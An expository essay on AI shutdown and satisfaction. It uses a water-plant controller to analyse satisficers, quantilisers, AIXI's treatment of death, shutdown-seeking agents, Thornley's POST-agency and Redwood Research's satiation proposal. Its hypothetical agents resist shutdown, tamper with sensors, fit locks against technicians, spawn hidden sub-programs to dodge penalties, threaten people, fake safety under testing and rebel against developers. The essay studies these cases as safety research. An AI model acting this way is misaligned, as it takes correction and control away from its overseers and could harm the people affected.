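| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.75 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 3 | −1 |

A *satisficer* can have any of these utility functions. Unlike the other agents, it accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set threshold instead of looking for the best one.

### The controller after its third tank

The controller succeeds on 60% of days, so it needs about five days on average to clean three tanks. If its utility is capped at three, every option after that scores 3, whether it works, alters the sensor or switches itself off. The agent for which nothing matters faced the same tie, and the controller's tie-breaking rule again determines what it does.

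As before, a penalty of 0.01 for each day of running breaks the tie in favour of stopping. This is the simplest case in which a satisfied agent prefers shutdown, and it needs both the cap and the penalty. Such a penalty also stops the bounded controller eventually. At 0.01 a day, it stops after seven tanks, because an eighth would raise its utility by 1/72, and a 0.6 chance of that is worth only about 0.008, which is less than the penalty for another day.

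A cap doesn't make the controller easier to switch off before it reaches its target. In the earlier example, a technician has a one-in-ten chance of cutting the power at the end of day four, and fitting a lock takes the first day. The uncapped controller left the cabinet open because a day's work was worth more to it than the lock. The capped controller needs only three tanks, so it has a day to spare for fitting the lock. It expects 2.91 tanks without the lock and 2.97 with it, so it fits the lock. After the third tank, it has no further use for it.

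These results assume that the controller knows how many tanks are clean. Suppose three tanks look clean, but there is a 1% chance that one of them isn't. Another day's work has a 0.6 chance of making up the shortfall, so its expected gain is 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 of a tank. That is more than a running cost of 0.001 a day but less than one of 0.01, so only the controller with the cheaper power supply goes back to work.

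### Checking without end

Nick Bostrom based a warning on this leftover doubt in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In a reading group's summary, *Superintelligence 12*, an agent wants only to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always gains more by becoming surer that there are ten than by doing nothing, because it could be miscounting or its memory could be faulty. It can always build more sensors and computers to check. Bostrom calls the result *infrastructure profusion*, in which an AI turns most of the available resources into equipment for its goal, at humanity's expense.

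The controller's gains shrink but never reach zero. Suppose it can't tell which of its extra days succeed. Each day then leaves 40% of the doubt that remained before it, so the gains from successive days are 0.006, 0.0024, 0.00096 and so on. If the running cost is 0.001 a day, the controller works two more days and stops, because the third day's gain would be smaller than that. It never stops if there is no running cost, since every extra day still adds a little.

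All those gains together come to only 0.01 of a tank, which is the doubt the controller began with. An agent that checks endlessly does so because it has nothing else to do with its time, and a very small competing interest is enough to stop it. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on three conditions:

1. The agent never becomes completely certain of success.
2. It can always do something that makes success more likely.
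3. Doing so costs it nothing that it values.

The first condition is realistic, since an agent that learns from evidence should rarely assign a probability of exactly 1 to anything. Designers have more control over the other two.

A deadline removes the second. If the controller's goal is for three tanks to be clean at noon on day six, then that afternoon it may still doubt that they were, but it can no longer change the result. The deadline has to be a definite time. A controller that wants three clean tanks "as soon as possible" may keep working to resolve its doubts, because late success is better than none.

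The third condition fails if the agent has other uses for its resources, or if checking is risky. Suppose the controller could reduce its doubt by taking over the town's computers, but there is a 1% chance that engineers would respond by draining dirty water into all three tanks. The plan has an expected loss of 0.03 of a tank and would gain at most 0.01. Bostrom had in mind a far more powerful agent, one that expected no effective resistance and so would not face this risk.

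A penalty for running also has to cover any programs the agent starts. A controller penalized for each day it operates could start a separate program to do the checking, then switch itself off to avoid further penalties. The controller would look satisfied to an observer, but its replacement would still be building sensors.

### Satisficers and maximisers

A satisficer seems to avoid endless checking because it doesn't need to be as sure as possible. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, gave the example of an agent that values each paperclip equally and has a threshold of nine. It is satisfied once it is 90% sure of having made ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. It then has no reason to make more or to keep counting the ones it has.

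But Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) argues that such an agent may not stay modest if it can rewrite itself. Let U be the agent's utility and E its expected value. Then, in general,

E(U, if a maximiser of U exists) ≥ E(U, if a satisficer of U exists)

A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes one with lower expected utility. So if a satisficer has a plan that meets its threshold, it can also meet the threshold by turning itself into a maximiser. This is easier than following the plan if the plan is complicated and the rewrite is simple. Armstrong allowed an exception for cases where other agents penalise maximisers.

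The inequality shows that a satisficer would accept becoming a maximiser, which is a weaker claim than that it would "want" to, as Armstrong's title puts it. Suppose the controller accepts any plan that yields at least three expected tanks. Working every day and rewriting itself as a maximiser each yield six, so both plans are acceptable. The controller takes whichever it finds first, so the danger depends on how it searches for plans and how easily it can alter its own code.

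A commenter, BruceyB, found a case where a satisficer's only acceptable plan is to become a maximiser. Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of nine paperclips, appears on a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. Sally knows that she would accept the nine, because they meet her threshold. Her expected total is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximiser would refuse the nine and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so Sally turns herself into a maximiser before the toss.

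The example works because Sally's threshold equals the best result anyone could expect from the game. With a threshold of 8.5, she wouldn't need to rewrite herself. She also wouldn't need to if she could choose a complete strategy in advance and keep to it. Armstrong took this to mean that satisficers who choose whole strategies would behave like maximisers. Another commenter pointed out that such a satisficer could still use its old tie-breaking rule when several strategies passed the threshold, so it would differ from a maximiser whenever the target was easy to reach.

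Other replies to Armstrong questioned whether a satisficer's threshold should apply to expected utility. His satisficer would be content with a 10<sup>−100</sup> chance of producing 10<sup>101</sup> paperclips, because the expected number is ten, even though it would almost certainly end up with none. An agent that maximises a capped number of paperclips rejects this gamble and makes nine. That agent is safer when offered unlikely but huge payoffs, but it is still a maximiser, and remaining uncertainty about whether it has succeeded can keep it checking.

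Someone commenting under the post suggested that a satisficer should also want to remain satisfied. The reply was that an agent forbidden ever to let its expected utility fall below the threshold would blind itself or turn itself off as soon as it got there, to avoid any bad news. Suppose the controller has a threshold of 2.9 clean tanks. It is certain that two tanks are clean and 99% sure of the third, so it expects 2.99. A sensor reading tomorrow might lower that expectation to 2, but if the controller switches off tonight, its expectation will never fall.

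The controller shuts down because it predicts that it might otherwise learn something unwelcome, a motive that ordinary maximisers and satisficers don't have. But it could get the same protection by staying on and disconnecting its sensors. It would then be deluding itself to stay content.

### Choosing among good plans at random

A satisficer is risky partly because its definition doesn't specify which acceptable plan it will choose. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduced a design by its research fellow Jessica Taylor that uses controlled randomness to make the choice. Taylor was concerned with goals that leave out something the operators care about. For example, a maximiser told to make money on the stock market doesn't consider whether it causes a crash.

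A *quantiliser* starts from a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible action. The probabilities might reflect how often a human operator would take each action. The quantiliser ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and picks from that part at random. A 0.1-quantiliser picks from the best 10% of the probability.

Keeping a tenth of the probability can make an action at most ten times as likely as it was. If B(a) is the base probability of action a and Q(a) is the quantiliser's, then Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q. For any hidden cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

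Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ B(a) × c(a)

A 0.1-quantiliser therefore has at most ten times the expected harm of the base distribution, even if nobody has told it what the harm is. If one in 100,000 of the plans human operators would choose would turn the controller into a maximiser, a 0.1-quantiliser chooses such a plan at most once in 10,000 times. Armstrong's satisficer might choose such a plan every time, if it is the first acceptable one that comes up.

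The guarantee depends on the base distribution. If one plan in a million would kill everyone, making it ten times as likely raises the chance to one in 100,000, which is still too high. The guarantee also weakens quickly if the agent quantilises separately each day. A particular ten-day sequence of actions could then become up to 10<sup>10</sup> times as likely, because each day contributes a factor of ten. Choosing a complete ten-day plan once keeps the factor at ten, but the agent then has to foresee everything it will need to do.

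In a reply to a reader of the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, a writer on risk-averse AIs called training a quantiliser an open problem. The writer proposed giving AIs diminishing marginal utility, so that each further gain adds less utility, as with the controller that scores n/(n + 1). Such an AI can still maximise expected utility.

A quantilising agent has no rule for stopping when it has enough. After the third tank, all the capped controller's options score the same, so if it breaks ties at random, its choice follows the base distribution. It would switch itself off about as often as a human operator with nothing left to do would switch it off.

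### Goals that can overshoot

Homeostatic goals give an agent a reason not to do too much. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025), Roland Pihlakas argued that designers should model agents on living things. An organism has to keep many quantities within an acceptable range, and too much food or heat harms it just as too little does. Because each goal is a range to stay within instead of a quantity to increase without limit, less depends on any one goal, and the agent has less incentive to do anything extreme.

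This kind of satisfaction usually requires the agent to keep running. Suppose the controller has to hold the chlorine in the water at a set level, the level drifts up or down by one unit each day, and the daily penalty is the square of the distance from the target. If the controller corrects the drift each evening, its penalty is zero. If it switches itself off, the drift accumulates, and the average penalty rises by 1 each day, from 1 on the first day to 10 on the tenth, for a total of 55. The running controller does little work and never tries to make more of anything, but it has a strong reason to avoid being shut down unless the level would stay on target without it.

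Remaining uncertainty can affect this agent too. It might keep adding sensors to bring the chlorine ever closer to the target, unless all levels within a range are equally good under its goal or adding sensors has a downside for it.

### Do language models respect a target?

A designer who writes a homeostatic utility function still has to get a trained system to follow it. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested language models on simple text-based control tasks that ran for many steps. At each step, the model received the current quantities and a reward for its last action, then chose its next one. In the homeostatic tasks, the reward fell when a quantity went above or below its target.

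Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, described how two models did on each task:

| Task | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Keep one quantity near its target despite random changes | Both largely succeeded |
| Keep two independent quantities near their targets | Both often pushed one far past its target, and sometimes neglected the other |
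| Harvest a resource that regrows | One took too little and fell into needless cycles, while the other took too much but never used it all up |
| Divide a limited harvest between two goods, each with diminishing returns | Both often maximised one good and ignored the other, but did much better with an explicit hint to balance them |

In the task with two targets, one model began to consume more of a quantity at each step than at the one before, although the reward showed that it already had too much. Failures usually came after a stretch of competent play, and the models rarely recovered. The record of past steps was still far from filling the models' context windows (the amount of text they can take in at once), so a lack of room doesn't explain the change.

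Pihlakas and colleagues suggested that the models may fall back on maximising without limit when they are confused, perhaps because of how developers combine rewards in training. A simpler explanation they suggested is that a model may start copying its own recent actions instead of responding to the situation. A model that has raised its consumption three times in a row may raise it again just to continue the pattern, which would look like insatiable appetite.

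The models succeeded with one target, which is evidence against a general inability to recognise "enough". The hint's effect in the harvesting task also suggests that they could balance two goods but didn't reliably keep doing so. The paper's tables show selected failures, so it's hard to tell how common they were, and other models might do better. Still, the models didn't behave like agents that want no more than they need, even though they were shown, at every step, a reward that penalised excess.

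### Giving an AI what it wants

Developers may not be able to choose an AI's goals precisely, but some of the unintended ones could be easy to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, recommends that developers consider satisfying them as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. It compares these goals to hunger. Hunger isn't a moral motive, but good people feel it too, and most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat.

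The main desire that developers might be able to satisfy is a desire for high reward. If an AI wants a grader to give its work a high score, developers can supply that score at almost no cost. If it wants its behaviour reinforced, they can compute the corresponding update and never deploy the updated model. Some existing models may also prefer not to be retired. Other wishes are too expensive or dangerous to grant, such as disabling monitoring, shaping the models that do a company's most important work, or collecting rewards that bring long-term power.

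To find out how much is enough, Redwood Research proposes offering the AI a choice on real tasks:

- a guaranteed payment S, perhaps with a small bonus for good work
- a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, and otherwise a neutral outcome, such as no payment.

Developers adjust S until the AI is roughly indifferent, then provide S on every similar task unless they catch the AI misbehaving. If the best outcome that takes few resources to provide has a utility of 1 and the neutral outcome has a utility of 0, S has a utility of 0.99. Suppose the AI could try to seize control, getting the best outcome with probability p and the neutral outcome if it fails. If it believes with probability b that the developers will provide S, it gains by rebelling only when p > 0.99 × b.

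With complete trust, the AI would rebel only if it were more than 99% sure of success. With b at 0.8, that threshold falls to 79%. An AI that expected a utility of only 0.3 from honest work would rebel if it were more than 30% sure. Satisfying an AI therefore removes most of its motive for a risky rebellion, but not for one that is nearly certain to succeed, because the AI, like the controller with its last 1% of doubt, still has a little to gain.

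The proposal is meant to keep AIs working, and Redwood Research hopes it would also improve their work. An AI that doesn't have to worry about its score might stop cutting corners and concentrate on helping, especially in safety research that people find hard to check. It would also have less reason to hide what it wants. The post applies this to a scenario by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which developers repeatedly punish a powerful AI for the misbehaviour they catch. The punishment selects for misbehaviour that is harder to catch, until the AI takes over. If the developers had given it full reward for each task, it would have had less to gain from misbehaving at every stage.

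Redwood Research doubts parts of its plan. The plan does not satisfy wishes that require many resources. If successful rebellion were worth 5 to the AI instead of 1, it would rebel at any chance of success above about 20%, even with complete trust. If an AI is partly ambitious, satisfying its more modest wishes might leave ambition as the main driver of its behavior. A vastly superhuman AI could be confident enough of success to rebel anyway, so the post recommends the plan only for a limited period.

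A satisfied AI might also get lazy. A desire for reward may be what keeps it trying after its code has failed a test for the tenth time. People who commented on drafts disagreed about this more than anything else. Some expected no loss of usefulness, while others thought failure was nearly certain. Training might restore the effort, but it could do this by making the AI harder to satisfy, much as people who get used to a higher income start to want more. If so, developers would have trouble producing an AI that is both content and hard-working.

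The plan depends most on finding out what an AI wants, and a first attempt was inconclusive. A Redwood Research author gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a draft of the proposal and a history question. The model could choose a guaranteed $50 donation to charity, plus $5 for a good answer, or a 90% chance of some other cheap thing it wanted. In one conversation it chose the donation and denied having hidden preferences, and in the other it refused to choose. The first offer was also flawed, because the guaranteed option was at least as good as the gamble. Two conversations with a model that had just read about the purpose of the test can't show whether it had no hidden preferences or preferred not to reveal them.

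One reader of the post objected that history offers little evidence that well-treated subjects don't revolt. Redwood Research had already accepted part of this, noting that people who oppose a regime have more time to organise against it once they have enough to eat. Its argument is about AIs whose main flaw is an easily satisfied desire, and developers would need good evidence that they had built such an AI before relying on its contentment.

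## How much being switched off is worth to the agent

The arguments for and against shutting down first differ on how being off ranks against the agent's other possible outcomes. Omohundro's chess robot resists being unplugged because an unplugged robot wins no games and scores 0, the lowest score it can get. An agent that counted its unmet desires as debts would switch itself off, because without desires it would also score 0, which is the highest score it can get.

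Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) showed in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that subtracting a constant from an idealised agent's rewards can be enough to make it seek its own end instead of avoiding it.

### Death as missing probability

Martin and colleagues studied AIXI, the theoretical agent on which Ring and Orseau based theirs. Some of the programs that AIXI uses to model its world run forever without producing another observation, and no general method can identify them all in advance. AIXI therefore has to use *semimeasures*, models whose probabilities can add up to less than 1.

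Martin and colleagues interpreted the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Suppose a model of the water plant predicts that, after a certain action, the sensor will report a clean tank with probability 0.5 and a dirty one with probability 0.4. The remaining 0.1 is the probability that no report arrives. In general, after a history h and an action a, the probability of death is

L(h, a) = 1 − Σ P(e | h, a)

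where each e is a *percept*, an observation together with its reward. An agent in this framework is a rule that takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action. If no new percept arrives, the rule has nothing to work on, and the agent never acts again.

A designer could instead model death as a *death state*, which the agent can never leave and in which it always receives the same reward. The designer must then choose that reward. Theorem 5 shows that the first approach also involves this choice, although it seems not to.

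Any model with missing probability can be extended with a "dead" percept that has exactly the missing probability, repeats forever once it has occurred, and gives a reward of 0. According to Theorem 5, every policy has the same value in the new model as in the old one. This is because a policy's value is a sum of rewards multiplied by their probabilities. Each term added for the dead percept is 0 because its reward is 0, and the other terms stay the same.

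AIXI therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, although nobody specified that value. Martin and colleagues concluded from the equivalence that an agent can reason effectively about its own death without explicitly representing it, let alone in a form its designers could recognise.

### The same plant on two reward scales

Theorems 7 and 8 concern an agent that already knows the true probabilities in its world. An action that makes death certain has a value of 0, because the agent receives no further rewards. The theorems assume that at least one available action has a value other than 0.

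Certain death has a value of 0. If rewards are never negative, the alternative must have a positive value, so the agent avoids certain death (Theorem 7). If all rewards are negative, every action that leaves some chance of survival has a value below 0, so the agent takes a certainly fatal action whenever one is available (Theorem 8).

For example, the water-plant controller's engineers could subtract 1 from each day's reward, so that the reward is 0 for a clean tank and −1 for a failed attempt. They might then also give it a reward of −1 for each of the ten days it is switched off.

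| Choice on the first morning | Original rewards | Subtract 1 for each day running | Subtract 1 for each day, running or off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work every day | 6 | −4 | −4 |
| Seize | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | −10 |

In the middle column, stopping beats working by 4 and ties with seizing the sensor. They tie because a seized sensor now gives a reward of exactly 0 a day, while Theorem 8 requires rewards below 0. Subtracting 1.1 instead of 1 would break the tie, giving −5 for working, −1 for seizing and 0 for stopping.

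The controller's forecasts of the tanks and the sensor are the same in all three columns. Engineers can usually subtract a constant from every reward without affecting an agent's choices, because every plan loses the same amount. But in the middle column, a plan loses 1 only for each day the controller runs, so working loses 10 and stopping loses nothing. Subtracting 1 for each day off as well removes this difference and restores the original order of the options and the gaps between them.

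If the engineers subtract c a day, working scores 6 − 10c, so it beats stopping only if c is below 0.6, the average daily reward for work. They would get the same preferences by leaving the rewards alone and giving the controller a reward of c for every day it is off. Subtracting 1 therefore makes a day off as good as a day that is certain to produce a clean tank, which engineers who made the change for numerical convenience would not have intended.

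Martin and colleagues suggested using the reward range as a *tripwire*, a safeguard that triggers when an AI becomes dangerous. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. Unlike other tripwires, this one would not require designers to specify a forbidden condition, which a clever agent might find a way around. But they acknowledged that an agent seeking its own destruction would also be a hazard, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design problem. They also warned that real agents may behave differently from the idealised ones they studied.

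### What surviving teaches an agent

AIXI doesn't start out knowing how dangerous its world is, and its own survival distorts what it learns. Suppose a controller initially gives equal probability to two descriptions of its plant. In the risky description, there is a 10% chance each night that somebody cuts the controller's power for good. The safe description is the same except that this never happens. Surviving a night is certain under the safe description but only 90% likely under the risky one, so each night the controller survives, the ratio of its belief in the risky description to its belief in the safe one falls by a tenth.

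After ten nights, the agent's confidence in the risky description has fallen from 50% to about 26%, and after thirty it is about 4%. Theorem 10 proves that, in general, the odds of the risky description never rise. Only the agent's death could be evidence for that description, and the agent can't learn from its death.

According to Theorem 11, if AIXI keeps surviving, its estimate of the probability of dying on its current path approaches zero, even if the true probability stays high. The proof relies on the particular starting probabilities AIXI gives its models, so it doesn't cover every learning agent of this kind.

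This inference is reasonable. If half of a large number of controllers were in risky plants, about 96% of those still running after thirty nights would be in safe ones. But a controller in a risky plant becomes steadily more wrong. Suppose it has survived thirty nights, has ten working days left, and could spend the first of them fitting a lock that removes the danger. It expects about 5.9 clean tanks without the lock and 5.4 with it, so it doesn't fit the lock. Because its plant is risky, the true expected number without the lock is about 3.9.

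AIXI can still believe that some actions would kill it. Martin and colleagues gave the example of a world in which one action is always safe and another means jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so its experience is the same whether or not the cliff is deadly, and its belief in the danger doesn't fade. It would become sure it was immortal only by taking risks and surviving them.

### Why rationality doesn't supply the number

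If an agent's preferences among outcomes and gambles are consistent in certain ways, expected-utility theory can represent them with a utility function u. The function a × u + b represents the same preferences for any positive a and any b, so the zero point is arbitrary, like 0 on a thermometer. We therefore can't tell from a utility of 0 whether running is better than being off until somebody has placed being off on the same scale.

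The theory can be used to check whether the value an agent places on being off fits its other preferences, but it can't determine that value. Two agents can agree on every probability, reason without error and still disagree about whether to shut down. Better foresight makes the controller's forecast of its rewards more accurate, but it doesn't change how large a day's reward must be for the controller to prefer staying on.

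An example in *The Shutdown Problem*, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, shows how easily an argument can assume a value for being switched off. An agent whose goal is to discover facts would rather discover none today and 101 tomorrow than 50 today and none tomorrow. Thornley stipulates that being shut down tomorrow is exactly as good for the agent as running and discovering nothing, so the agent would give up 50 facts today to prevent shutdown and discover 101 tomorrow. If being off were instead as good as a day with 60 facts, an agent that simply added up the days would take the 50 facts and let itself be shut down, because that would be worth 110 rather than 101.

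The value of being switched off is less open to choice when an agent's goal concerns the state of the world. The controller that counts clean tanks already ranks futures in which it is off, because those futures contain tanks too. Subtracting 1 from the utility of every future doesn't change the ranking, since the futures in which the controller is off lose 1 as well. This is why Omohundro's argument works well for goals about chess games and paperclips. The goal of an agent that adds up a score for each step it runs doesn't determine the value of shutdown, because there are no steps after shutdown to score.

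Even so, the designers of the tank-counting controller chose a goal that gives being off no value in itself. They could have chosen otherwise.

### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein and his co-author Pamela Robinson would have the agent value being off above everything else, and use its surroundings to keep it from shutting down. In one of their examples, the engineers lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and offer the AI access in exchange for completing tasks. If the AI learns to hack, it opens the safe and switches itself off. In another, the engineers command the AI not to shut down, so it can do so only if it learns to disobey.

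Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is an easier goal to specify than human flourishing. Engineers could define it as a fall in the AI's computing power below some threshold, and train the AI by rewarding it each time it presses a shutdown button. The goal also avoids most of the endless checking that Bostrom feared, because an agent that has shut down can't check anything. An agent also can't wrongly believe that it has shut down, since any agent that is thinking is still running. It could still take precautions beforehand, and might disempower people first if it feared having only one chance. Goldstein and Robinson answer that people might block such an attempt, so trying to shut down directly would be more reliable.

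The main objection is that people switch off machines that misbehave, so an agent that scores higher when it is off has a reason to misbehave. Suppose the controller scores −1 for each day it runs and 0 for being off, and its ten-day limit no longer applies. If its engineers switch it off once it has cleaned six tanks, which takes ten days on average, it scores −10 on average. If it fouls the water on the first day and they cut the power that evening, it scores −1.

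Goldstein and Robinson regard this as a fault in the design of the AI's surroundings, which people can correct because the AI ends up switched off and they can try again. They suggest responding to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown that leaves the AI enough computing power to stay on but not to cause trouble. If the engineers kept the controller in that condition for twenty days, fouling the water would score −21 and cleaning tanks would be the better route. They also suggest using these AIs only during development and giving the finished product another goal. Users would then not have to deal with an AI that keeps trying to get itself switched off, but the product would lose the tripwire.

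Readers of a draft that Goldstein and Robinson posted online thought the danger was greater than this. One imagined an AI threatening to blow up a building unless people shut it down. An AI that wanted staples would have a reason not to make such a threat, because people might switch it off before it got any. A shutdown-seeking AI would not have that reason, because it wants to be switched off. Another reader thought people should commit to shutting such an AI down immediately, since each failure would push developers towards better designs.

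That advice is hard to combine with slow shutdown. If the engineers shut the AI down immediately, they end the danger but reward the AI for making a threat. Slow shutdown removes that reward but leaves a threatening machine partly running, so it works only if the engineers can take away nearly all of the AI's power before it does serious harm. An AI they could control that well would be less worrying in the first place.

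Other objections concern what the AI takes "off" to mean:

- It may come to value pressing the button instead of being off, and disable the button so that it can go on pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that negative rewards, as in Martin and colleagues' model, might build the goal in more deeply.
- It may expect people to switch it on again. One reader thought that it would then try to control both switches, or destroy itself so thoroughly that nobody could restart it.
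- It may regard every copy as part of itself. In the worst case that Goldstein and Robinson mention, it tries to destroy the whole world to be sure that no copy survives.

One reader doubted that "itself" has a clear meaning for present-day language models. Shutting down could mean ending a single computation, stopping every running copy, or erasing the stored network and all the modified versions made from it. The reader added that any version that lost the shutdown goal would be more likely to remain in use, and that a model trained to press a button in a simple simulated world might learn to do it only there. The draft's authors replied that agents built on language models can receive their goals in plain English, and that "be shut down" is fairly clear by that standard, though they conceded that the details are difficult.

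### The narrow gap between resisting and seeking

Designers might prefer an agent that neither seeks shutdown nor resists it. Thornley proved three theorems about why such an agent is hard to build.

The first concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. Suppose the agent loses nothing by taking any of these actions and doesn't mind interfering with the button. Under some modest conditions on its preferences, it will try to prevent the press if it prefers to keep running, and try to get the button pressed if it prefers to be off. It reliably leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two.

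The second theorem shows how rarely that happens if the agent's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or regards them as exactly equal. Suppose the fact-finding agent has six possible short lives, one for each number of facts it could discover from 0 to 5, and six possible long lives with the same numbers. Because it prefers more facts to fewer among lives of the same length, each short life can be exactly as good as at most one long life, so at most 6 of the 36 pairs can be equal. In the other 30 or more, the agent prefers either the short life or the long one. Similarly, if the controller were indifferent between three clean tanks in five days and six in ten days, the prospect of a seventh tank would be enough to make it favour the longer life.

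According to the third theorem, a patient agent will in some cases give up part of its goal now to prevent or cause shutdown later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. A useful agent needs some patience because it must sometimes accept less now to get more later. Making it impatient would therefore limit both its interference with shutdown and its usefulness.

One response is *utility indifference*, a method Stuart Armstrong developed. It adds a correction term to the agent's utility function that adjusts so that having the shutdown button pressed is always exactly as good for the agent as not having it pressed. Goldstein and Robinson grant that this would avoid manipulation, but they expect it to be much harder to train than a simple desire to be off. An agent indifferent to the button also has no reason to keep it working.

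### Agents that don't compare lives of different lengths

The second theorem fails if the agent's preferences are incomplete. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories (possible lives) of the same length. The controller would prefer seven clean tanks in ten days to six in ten days, but would have no preference between either and three in five days.

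No single utility scale can represent these preferences. If three tanks in five days had the same utility as each of the ten-day lives, the two ten-day lives would have the same utility, and the agent would not prefer one to the other. People often have preferences like this. Thornley's example is someone who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always picks mint with chips over plain mint.

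Thornley uses "preference" to mean only a pattern of behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference between them if it sometimes chooses X and sometimes Y.

Thornley argues that the agent would not sometimes resist shutdown at random, because real choices are between gambles. Whatever a competent agent does, there should be some chance that it will be shut down early and some chance that it will be shut down late. It can therefore compare two options separately for each possible length of life. In Thornley's example, a paperclip-making agent can let people shut it down or put one paperclip's worth of effort into resisting.

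| | Chance of shutdown after step 1 | Paperclips if shut down after step 1 | Paperclips if shut down after step 2 | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.9 | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, because it expects 1.8 paperclips if it resists and 1.2 if it doesn't. For an agent of Thornley's kind, allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip whether its life is short or long. It gives no weight to the change in the odds of a long life, so it allows shutdown. Thornley calls this *neutrality*, and proves that it follows from the agent's lack of preference between short and long lives if the agent also won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes it has no preference between. For the same reason, the agent won't give anything up to bring about shutdown.

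Under a stronger version of neutrality, the agent acts like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect its chance of being shut down at any moment. It can still invest for the future. A robot like this can still look out for cars, because shutdown means receiving a particular signal, and being run over doesn't count.

The agent will also be reckless. Suppose it can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of being shut down right afterwards, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of being shut down. If it survives, it will earn another $100 either way. The agent steals, because stealing leaves it with $1 more whether it is shut down or survives. Thornley replies that the agent also lets people shut it down, so they can retrain it to dislike stealing and try again.

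The argument that the agent won't resist shutdown assumes that resisting leaves it worse off at every length of life, and Thornley discusses cases in which it doesn't. An agent might happen to build its factory on top of the shutdown button, which is a reason to have several buttons. Or it might treat having resisted and survived as evidence of its own power. Suppose that in the table above, an agent that resists and survives could expect to make 10 paperclips at the second step. Resisting would then give it fewer paperclips in a short life but more in a long one, so neutrality would no longer rule out resisting. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even better evidence of power. The agent would therefore put little effort into resisting and would rarely succeed.

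An agent might also arrange in advance to stay on only if things go well. In one of Thornley's cases, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if a coin toss goes well. This raises the average payoff of its long lives from 2.5 to about 3.3, because more of the lucky lives become long ones, even though the agent wouldn't spend resources to resist after seeing the coin land. Thornley expects the resources needed to build such robots to discourage this in most cases, and expects an agent that builds one anyway to choose the method that uses the fewest resources, which people are likely to notice.

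An agent that knew exactly when each action would lead to its shutdown would no longer be comparing gambles that cover the same possible lifespans. If allowing shutdown meant living exactly five days and resisting meant living exactly ten, the agent would have no preference between them and would sometimes resist. Thornley regards such certainty as a sign of incompetence, because an agent that gives something zero probability can't learn from evidence that it was wrong. That is a good reason to expect real agents to keep some doubt. The proposal therefore works for agents that forecast their future well, but not for the agent with complete foresight that the forum posters imagined.

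To train an agent to have no preference between lives of different lengths, engineers give it less reward if it repeatedly chooses the same length. They also prevent it from remembering which lengths it chose before, so that choosing at random works best. Thornley reports that this worked in simple agents trained by reward. It is still unclear whether a system that already understands shutdown would learn the same lack of preference.

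### Finding out how a real system ranks being off

To learn how an agent ranks being switched off against staying on, researchers would need to know what the finished system chooses and how it represents those options. The rewards engineers used in training aren't enough, because a trained network might not aim at reward at all. The reward scale can still shape the network's habits if its actions affect how long each training run lasts.

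Researchers could use Thornley's behavioural definition to test how much being off is worth to a system. They could repeatedly offer it the choice between shutting down now and working for another ten days, and vary how much it would achieve in those days. If it always shuts down when it expects fewer than two clean tanks and always works when it expects more, being off is worth about two tanks to it. If it chooses at random, they could slightly improve one option to find out why. An indifferent system would then always take the improved option, while one that doesn't compare lives of different lengths would still choose at random.

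The researchers would also have to establish what the system expects to happen after shutdown. A system that expects engineers to restart it tomorrow, or knows that a thousand copies will carry on its work, may accept shutdown readily but still resist the permanent shutdown of itself and every copy. A system that cares about the tanks may accept shutdown because it expects a better controller to take over, so its choice would depend on its opinion of the replacement. Varying these facts one at a time would help separate the explanations, provided the system believed what the researchers told it.

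Even consistent answers might not hold outside the test. Goldstein and Robinson note that a dangerous AI could recognise a test and imitate a safe one until people released it. Thornley describes two further problems that don't require deception. An agent trained not to block its shutdown button might learn to avoid only the methods that came up in training, such as standing in the way. It might still make a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. The agent might also learn a general aversion to interfering that is too weak. A controller that always left its button alone when six tanks were at stake might still block it when a new pump offered six thousand.

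## Goals and forecasts that refer to the agent itself

An agent that wants to be satisfied has a goal that refers to itself, and an agent that plans several days ahead has to forecast its own choices. Such goals and forecasts can be circular. The forum posters' machine, which stops because it foresees its own satisfaction, has both. Whether it makes sense therefore depends on which kinds of circularity are harmless.

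### Satisfaction that depends on later satisfaction

Let s<sub>t</sub> be an agent's satisfaction on day t. Suppose the agent is exactly as satisfied today as it expects to be tomorrow, and nothing else counts:

s<sub>t</sub> = s<sub>t+1</sub>

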